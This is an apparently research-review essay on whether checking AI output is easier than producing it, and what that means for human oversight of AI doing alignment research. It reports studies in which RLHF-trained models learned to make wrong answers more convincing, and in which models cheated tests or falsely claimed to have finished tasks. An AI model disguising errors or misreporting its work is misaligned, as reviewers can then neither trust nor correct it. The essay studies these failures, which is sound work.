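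Rice's theorem shows that no automatic method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version that applies both to discovering true statements about a program and to checking statements that someone else proposes. They also give a precise sense in which discovering is harder. So checking can be easier than discovering even when no general method exists for either.

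The definition of NP has the same gap, since it guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". A timetable proves that a school can fit in its exams, but if they don't fit, there may be no proof much shorter than a search through the possible timetables.

A claim of optimality is also a claim of absence, because "this is the best route" means that no better route exists. A van that visits 20 towns and returns to its starting point can do so in about 61 million billion different orders. A reviewer can measure the proposed route but can't tell from it whether a shorter one exists. Some optimality claims have short proofs, though. If a planner loads 3,100 kg of parcels into four vans that can each carry 1,000 kg, the total weight proves that three vans would not be enough. If the parcels weigh 2,900 kg but their individual weights combine awkwardly, the planner may still need four vans,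 but the total weight no longer proves it, and there may be no other short proof.

The evidence that would show whether claims about long-run effects are true does not exist yet. If a system predicts that a drug will be safe over thirty years of use, a reviewer can check its interpretation of the trials so far, but the patient needs an answer before the thirty-year outcome is known.

### Christiano and Leike against Wentworth

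How often checking an answer is easier than producing it matters a great deal to people who want AI systems to take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If evaluating this research is much easier than doing it, humans can delegate the work and keep the final say.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, argues that checking is easier. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, Christiano cites experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a fuller case in 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Besides NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, Leike gives everyday examples: sports fans can recognise great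 play they could not produce, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it took to do.

Leike also gives figures from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12 hours across four reviewers. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, not far above the 62.5% expected if two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Committees can also agree and still be wrong, for example if both are impressed by a pointless equation, as many of Eriksson's readers were.

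Leike also lists exceptions. A shopper cannot tell whether a food supplement contains the ingredients on its label without a laboratory test. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. If a reviewer is not allowed to run a piece of code because it could be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking an answer is generally easier than producing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that citing NP as evidence is circular, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. As a counterexample, the post uses programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

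Several commenters objected that a reviewer does not have to accept every program, and can send back any that doesn't obviously halt or ask for a proof that it does. This is a good objection. The product of two large primes, for instance, is easy to make and very hard to recognise as one, but whoever made it can hand over the primes. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends on whether the reviewer can insist on a certificate, and whether one exists for the property they care about.

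Wentworth replied that the trouble comes from adversaries, and that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Wentworth said the same of investigating fraud. A critic answered that delegating work to AI requires only a reasonable chance of catching each problem. The critic added that other AI systems could look for problems, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person can judge a suspected bug much more easily if they know which line to look at and which input triggers it.

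Wentworth doubted that people would notice the counterexamples to this optimism even if they were common. The opponent suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, as in computer security, where someone can carry out the attack. They cited a contest for harmful programs that look innocent, and said that in the entries they had looked at, laypeople could soon recognise the trick once someone explained it. This is one person's impression, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

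Another commenter raised what seems to me the hardest problem for the optimists. Fixing every flaw that an AI system reports gives no one a reason to believe that none are left, because each reported flaw comes with proof that a reviewer can check, but the lack of further reports comes with no proof that the rest of the output is sound.

Much of the dispute depends on what share of flaws the reviewer needs to catch. Christiano's view fits ordinary bugs in a research assistant's code well, because catching most of them and fixing the rest later is good enough. If a single missed flaw could do irreparable harm, checking may not be easy enough even if it is easier than producing. Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, treats the ease of verification as the root of a much wider disagreement, since someone who thinks verification is generally easy will also think that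 delegation generally works. Both sides argue from examples they chose themselves, and neither has shown how often checking is easy across the tasks people would actually delegate.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" to help identify tasks that are difficult to supervise. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define what makes something a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

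| Output | What would settle it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a large number | Multiplying them | Crisp |
| The Jacobian counterexample | Arithmetic and some calculus | Crisp |
| A long proof | Checking every step | Crisp, but often only for experts |
| "This picture shows a bus" | Looking at it | Fuzzy, easy to supervise |
| "This experiment shows that the AI is honest" | No agreed test | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |

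The claim "this program has no exploitable flaw" does not fit neatly into the table. Once someone has defined a flaw, the claim is either true or false, so it isn't fuzzy in the way that a judgement about honesty is. But it isn't crisp either, because there may be no short proof of it that anyone could check.

A single piece of work can also be partly crisp and partly fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of AI agents that try to provoke another system into misbehaving. A reviewer can confirm that the agents' code runs. But the agents also decided which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up and how to interpret the results, and the fact that the code runs is no evidence that those decisions were sound.

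Judging a whole body of evidence is harder still. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least one in ten. Even if the calculations in all ten studies are flawless, a reviewer may not know whether the studies share such an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this could make an unsafe AI system look safe.

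Most sciences can correct poor judgements over time. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people cannot count on the same correction when they decide whether a powerful AI system is safe to release, because they might discover a mistake only through the harm it causes.

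Checking a certificate will not improve anyone's judgement of whether an answer looks right, because it doesn't require that judgement. A person who works through the table of three points learns that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three variables without asking whether the map looks right. If the same AI system then gives them a 60-page proof of the two-variable case, they will be no better at judging whether it looks right than before.

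## Do errors become harder to see as systems improve?

If a company replaces its AI system with a better one and keeps the same reviewers, they may miss a larger share of the errors even though the new system makes fewer. This can happen through selection, if improvement removes gross errors faster than subtle ones and leaves mostly subtle ones behind. In that case, the work the reviewers accept still gets better. It can also happen through optimisation for approval, if training rewards answers that people like and the system learns to make its errors less noticeable. The accepted work can then get worse.

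### A better system and a lower catch rate

A hypothetical reviewer catches 90% of gross errors and 10% of subtle ones. An early system gets 300 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, 200 with gross errors and 100 with subtle ones. The reviewer catches 180 of the gross errors and 10 of the subtle ones, or 63% of all errors. Of the 810 outputs that get through, 110 (13.6%) are wrong.

A later system gets only 60 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, with 10 gross errors and 50 subtle ones. The same reviewer catches 9 of the gross errors and 5 of the subtle ones, so the catch rate falls to 23%. But only 46 of the 986 accepted outputs are wrong, or 4.7%, so anyone who uses the accepted work is much better off.

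The catch rate here is 0.1 + 0.8g, where g is the share of errors that are gross, so it does not depend on how many errors the system makes. If an improvement halved both kinds of error, the catch rate would stay at 63%.

The example so far assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct output. If the reviewer instead rejects 5% of correct outputs, they reject 35 correct and 190 wrong outputs from the early system, so 84% of the rejections are justified. They reject 47 correct and 14 wrong outputs from the later system, so only 23% are justified. A reviewer who learns that about three in four of their objections were mistaken has good reason to object less often, which would lower the catch rate further.

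An organisation could easily misread these results. Suppose it measured the reviewer's catch rate on the early system as 63% and assumes the rate hasn't changed. When the reviewer finds 14 errors in 1,000 outputs from the later system, the organisation will estimate that there were 22 errors and that 8 got through, when 46 actually did.

The figures of 90% and 10% are invented, and real reviewers may not differ so sharply between the two kinds of error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos without knowing which ratings contained planted errors. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. If reviewers catch gross errors at the four-point rate and subtle errors at the two-point rate, the overall catch rate falls from 46% for the early system to 33% for the later one, a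 much smaller drop than with the invented figures. The share of rejections that are justified still falls from 67% to 18%, mostly because there are fewer errors left to find.

The argument also assumes that improvement removes gross errors first. The closest test of this used AI models as the reviewers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. The judges caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. They rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. The drop is therefore probably not just because strong models fail mainly on hard problems.

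When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of a small and a larger model from the same family, about three quarters of the accuracy gap between them disappeared, as expected if the smaller model's errors are easier to remove. This is good evidence of selection among the models of that time, the largest of which are now far behind the frontier, but it does not show how quickly a human reviewer's catch rate falls as models improve.

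### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. An error lowers the score only if the person or the second model detects it, so the language model can raise its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to detect.

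To see how this differs from selection, suppose training on approval leaves the early system's error rate at 30% but turns half its gross errors into subtle ones.

| | Early system | Later system | Early system with half its gross errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross errors per 1,000 outputs | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Subtle errors per 1,000 outputs | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 63% | 23% | 37% |
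| Errors among accepted outputs | 13.6% | 4.7% | 21.3% |
| Justified rejections, with a 5% false alarm rate | 84% | 23% | 76% |

The disguised system leaves the user with more errors than the early one. Yet it looks like an improvement to the organisation, because the reviewer rejects only 145 of its outputs per 1,000, down from 225. Real training could both reduce the number of errors and make the remaining ones harder to spot. A system with 10 gross errors and 150 subtle ones makes about half as many errors as the early system, but 13.9% of its outputs that pass review are wrong, slightly more than for the early system.

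*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe this in people, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs.

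Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows the share of all verdicts that were mistaken, and how often reviewers caught the error on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
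| Story questions, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Selection cannot explain the lower catch rates, because each comparison uses questions that the model failed both times. Inattention does not explain them either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training.

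The wrong answers changed after training. Before training, the model might begin an argument by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. Its programs became more tangled, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program written before training failed the first test a student tried, although it passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. The program written after training passed every test the students wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's.

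Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the stories so short that the model had too little text to work out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

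They repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems. Wen's team replied that a reward model that isn't given the story imitates reviewers who have no time to check a long text.

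The critique badly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But the flawed experiment is still a fair model of review by a non-expert, because a judge who has not seen the story, like one who cannot follow the subject, has to rely on how convincing the argument is. Once the judge could check answers against the story, correct answers evidently won approval more easily. Optimisation for approval should therefore do the most harm where reviewers are least able to check. Even there the harm is not certain, because when Chandna and colleagues tested their newer model with the shortened stories and uninformed judge restored, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as approval rose.

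In two later experiments, approval and usefulness diverged in a simulated shop. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the shopping assistant could see each product's features but the customer could not. As training went on, customers' ratings rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models were 8K, when none were. The assistant improved on both measures when customers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving their rating.

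*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that after this kind of training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In the shopping task, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading half-truths became more common.

Liang and colleagues trained their assistants with another AI model playing the customer, so their result is evidence about the incentive, not about how often people miss errors. The result also depends on the customer being unable to see the product's features. A shopper who could read the specification would have caught the false claim about the television.

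### Are AI researchers' errors harder to spot than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues apply this concern to AI systems that do alignment research, much of which consists of fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. They give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find errors in this work harder to spot than errors in human research. One is that AI systems are optimised for approval. Human researchers also want to impress their reviewers, but training adjusts an AI system over many thousands of examples to make it better at doing so. Researchers have tested this reason more directly than the others, with the mixed results above.

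They also expect AI systems to make alien mistakes, which a reviewer would not think to look for because they do not resemble human ones. For instance, an agent testing whether another model schemes might name the file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The mistake takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer who has only worked with people may never check the file names.

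*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models fail in unfamiliar places. It compared people and 18 recent models on simple questions. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Unfamiliar failures are not always harder to spot, because a mistake that no person would make can be glaring.

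A third reason is that AI systems share training data and methods, and copies of one system share everything, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of separate human researchers. Kelly and colleagues found an example in four nearly identical spatial puzzles given to 18 models from three companies. Fifteen of the models failed one version, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper on markets for expert services, cites findings by Kim et al. (2025) and Goel et al. (2025) that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, a reviewer should treat agreement among several systems as weaker evidence than agreement among several independent people.

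Bowkis and colleagues argue for the remaining two reasons but offer no measurements of reviewers. One is that agents can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers may hurry, and the assumptions that papers share become harder to trace. The other is that future research may rely on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case a reviewer could not catch an error even with unlimited time.

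The figures in the paper measure how often models misbehave, not how often reviewers fail to notice. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

To test their main claim, someone would have to give the same reviewers human and AI research with known errors and compare the catch rates. They suggest a related exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Deliberate errors may be a poor substitute for accidental ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage code. It did little better than guessing on the flawed programs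 produced by their own training.

### Strong models that miscount coffee mugs

The best systems still make gross errors, although selection implies that these should be nearly gone. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from 544 questions that need no expertise, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People working alone answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, usually in about a minute.

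The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. On average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each in 86% of the groups. These results show that a model can be far ahead of its reviewers in mathematics and still make mistakes that the same reviewers could correct. They do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

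Most of these errors would still pass a plausibility check. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and in 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. "Five mugs" sounds as reasonable as "four mugs". To find the error, the reviewer has to look at the picture and count, which means redoing the work. Here that takes a minute, but a reviewer who trusts the system may not bother.

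A reviewer who checks answers by redoing the work can reject more correct answers than wrong ones when the system is usually right. Suppose a person answers 1,000 of these questions with 91% accuracy, the best model answers them with 97.8% accuracy, and the person rejects every model answer that differs from their own. If their mistakes are independent, the person will reject about 88 correct answers and at most 22 wrong ones. Only about one rejection in five will be justified, even though Kelly and colleagues chose these questions because people find them easy. The person can avoid most of the mistaken rejections by counting again whenever the two answers disagree.

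Newer models also make fewer of these errors. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on all 16 attempts for 50% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, for 74%. So simple visual mistakes are disappearing too, but later than the selection argument implies.

Earlier models showed a similar pattern. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones. This counts against the idea that the most visible errors always disappear first.

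Their results fit it well in another respect. When the oldest models failed, they often produced text that did not answer the question at all, which any reviewer would notice. Later models with more training on instructions and feedback gave plausible wrong answers instead. The researchers also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge the models' answers. These reviewers often accepted wrong answers, and they did not reject more answers to questions they could see were difficult. They did well only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers take little work to confirm. But the results of these judgments are grouped by question difficulty, not model age, so they show that people miss many errors but not that they miss more as models improve.

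### Does the weaker partner still help?

If reviewers contribute less as systems improve, their changes should eventually stop making the output better. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of answers to medical questions, physicians could improve answers by models from 2024 but not answers by models released in April 2025, as judged by the test's scoring criteria. This is one of the few comparisons between generations of models with skilled reviewers, and its result is consistent with that expectation. It does not show that the physicians overlooked errors, though, because an answer can also be hard to improve if little is wrong with it.

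*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the person was better alone, the combination outperformed the person by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, adding the person lowered performance by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

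Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI, which is roughly what one would expect from Kruger and Dunning's grading experiment.

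This is strong evidence that an outclassed reviewer often makes results worse, but it is weak evidence that errors become harder to see. The experiments compare different tasks, not successive versions of one system. Even if errors stay just as easy to see, a reviewer can do harm because false alarms eventually outweigh catches as the system improves.

The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found only 10 in which any participants were told the right answer after each case. In studies with that feedback, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, and in the others it did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero.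 The contrast was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

If feedback does help, reviewers will get the least of it on the tasks where they most need it. A participant in an experiment can learn within a second that they misidentified a bird, but a reviewer who accepts a subtle error in a proof or a safety assessment may not find out for years, and in the meantime will count it among the cases the system got right.

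## Can reviewers spot subtly wrong code?

In two experiments from 2026, programmers missed more than half of the subtle errors in the code they reviewed, and most of them felt sure of their verdicts. Yet code ought to be one of the easier kinds of AI output to review, because a programmer can run it and see what it does.

A programmer might want to test a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. To do this, the programmer might ask an AI model for an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives an example of an assertion a model might write. It requires that if the function returns True, the list contains numbers i and j, with i ≠ j, that differ by less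 than the threshold.

This reads like a restatement of the task, and the proviso i ≠ j looks like a sensible precaution. Without it, the assertion would compare each number with itself, find a difference of zero, and pass for any list with a number in it. Programmers write i ≠ j for this purpose all the time, but usually i and j are positions in the list. Here they are the numbers themselves, so the proviso also excludes two separate entries that happen to be equal. With a threshold of 0.5, the assertion behaves like this:

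| List | Function's answer | Is the answer right? | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.3, 9.0 | True | Yes | Passes |
| 1.0, 5.0, 9.0 | False | Yes | Passes |
| 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 | True | Yes | Fails |
| 1.0, 1.3, 9.0 | False | No | Passes |

In the third row, two numbers are equal and the function correctly answers True, but the assertion raises an error. A programmer who trusted the assertion might wrongly change the function to ignore duplicates. The last row shows that the condition also applies only when the answer is True, so a function that always answered False would never fail.

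In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, only 17.6% of the programmers who judged this assertion recognised that it was wrong. Anyone who tries a list with a repeated number can see the problem, but the wording doesn't prompt readers to try one.

### Three experiments, from business users to programmers

People who cannot program now have AI systems write code for them, often to analyse a spreadsheet, and may see only a description of what the code did. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight such analyses of a hypothetical TV company's sales. To guard against inattention, the study included a highlighted note on every task warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before looking for flaws, and the three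 best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

The group caught none of the flaws consistently. In one task, the AI searched for the spending that would maximise sales, but only within the range the company had already tried. All ten participants missed this, although spotting it required no knowledge of statistics. They were better at objecting to what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, even though marketers presumably know more about holidays than most people. Some also objected to things that were fine. One thought the AI should have used more data to test its model than to train it, which reverses the usual practice.

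Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants answers with the steps set out separately. This helped people notice one simple flaw: the AI had tried only a price of $1,000 when it was supposed to consider prices between $800 and $1,200. Eight of the nine people who saw just the separate steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. A gap that large between such small groups would arise by chance about one time in seven. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine people noticed. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

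Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, assertions that older AI models had written for short functions. The programmers caught only 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and mistakenly rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not they were right.

If half of the assertions are correct, about 59% of those these programmers accept will be correct, so their approval is only weak evidence that an assertion is correct. They would judge more assertions correctly than someone who accepts everything only if fewer than about 65% of the assertions were correct.

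Explanatory comments did not help. The programmers judged 63% of assertions correctly when there was no comment, and 54% when a comment described only part of what the assertion required. That drop could be due to chance, but the rise in their confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25, probably was not.

Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged assertions. They often compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing. One assertion should have required its inputs to be whole numbers but didn't, and 75% of the programmers in the main experiment caught the error. In the assertion about close numbers, each clause seems to match one in the description, but one means something slightly different.

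Trying an example that breaks the assertion would have exposed the error. The programmers who thought aloud did this in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they did it only after they had begun to suspect the assertion.

In the third experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first output. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed the project's automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect, one that passed those checks, in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

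Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. They noticed another four that they failed to repair, so their catch rate was about 45%, close to the figure for assertions. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unresolved (79%).

One task was to add up a member's charges, some of which the company had refunded. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

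### Was it lack of skill or lack of attention?

Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far participants got with each silent defect, which helps distinguish people who could not find it from those who did not look.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
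| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Neglect of the kind that automation bias would predict explains at most six of the failures. Participants who produced output that exposed the defect but misread it probably lacked some skill. The 23 general checks are harder to classify, because a person who asks the agent to "check" its own code may be saving effort or may not know a better way to check it.

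Skill seems to have mattered. Participants who rated themselves beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two silent defects to find, so one more success would have raised the beginners' figure by about eight points. A trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in 25. Kaufman and Murali, who had more than twice as many participants, found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy. Spotting some errors may depend more on close reading than on experience, but neither experiment tested that.

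Skill was evidently not the only factor, since 16 participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so this does not prove that spending longer helps. But Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who had nothing to repair, also took longer when they caught a wrong assertion (123 seconds on average) than when they accepted one (97 seconds).

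A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, and the higher one is not much better than the 39% that participants resolved before any visible failure. The result justifies a larger experiment, but not yet the practice of planting failures in people's work to keep them alert.

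After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had really performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They can't have learned much Python in the meantime, and they were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks (91% did, compared with 92% before). But their checks produced evidence of the defect more often (57%, up from 42%), and they recognised that evidence more often. One participant noticed that the requirements said the code should ignore capital letters but the supplied example never tested this, so they tested it themselves. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the results still suggest that some people who were able and willing to check had been choosing tests that could not have failed.

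Both experiments were large enough to show that confident programmers often approve subtly wrong code, at least in short exercises with errors that researchers selected, but too small to measure how much of the problem is due to inability and how much to inattention.

### Code that works but is not safe

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because the code does everything the user asked. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that imports documents from an archive, a single file that contains many others. The program handles ordinary archives correctly, so a user who tries it on their own will see nothing wrong. But an attacker can build an archive containing a file whose name points to another folder, and the program will write the file there, perhaps overwriting something important.

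Wu and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code, and asked six AI agents to write it again. The amount removed ranged from a single function to a large part of a project. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and another carried out the original attack. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, so about two thirds or more of every agent's working solutions failed the security tests.

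In each of these tasks, the original developers had made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured the harder cases, so the figures overstate how often AI-written code in general is unsafe. They still show how little a functional test reveals when there is a security risk.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an earlier set of 186 tasks from features that human programmers had written with a vulnerability and later repaired. A task qualified only if the programmers' original, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent completed 57% of the tasks but only 11.8% securely.

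*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that the stronger ones write safer code. On Zhao's tasks, however, the frontier models still pass the functional tests 38 to 44 percentage points more often than the security tests. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports a gain of 11.5 points on the same tasks from training agents to plan and test for hidden risks.

There is much less evidence on whether people notice these flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is an observational study of 14 programmers working with AI assistants, two of whom caught a security problem that nobody had mentioned. One saw at once that the code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could impersonate another user. The other asked the AI whether there were any further security concerns. The remaining twelve either did not review the code for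 security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

Kadam also cites a user study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant produced less secure code and more often believed it was safe. Neither study measured how often reviewers caught flawed code.

### When the tests pass and the maintainers refuse

Tests are a natural alternative to reading code, since people miss so much when they read it. A test checks the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first, but only for what someone wrote it to check.

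*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared tests with expert judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted. They did not know who or what had written each change.

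The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment matters because they approved only 68% of the human changes that the projects had accepted. With it, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, which users of the software might never notice. Others were for changes that broke something else or did not solve the problem.

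METR's earlier comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and its own staff did the reviewing. The new one covers 95 tasks and five models, but the changes are much shorter, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines compared with more than 500 before. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would.

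Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different but equally good solution. Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues inherited had the opposite problem. They checked a program's text rather than its behavior, so a program could sometimes pass because it contained the right comment. Security experts rewrote the tests before the researchers used them.

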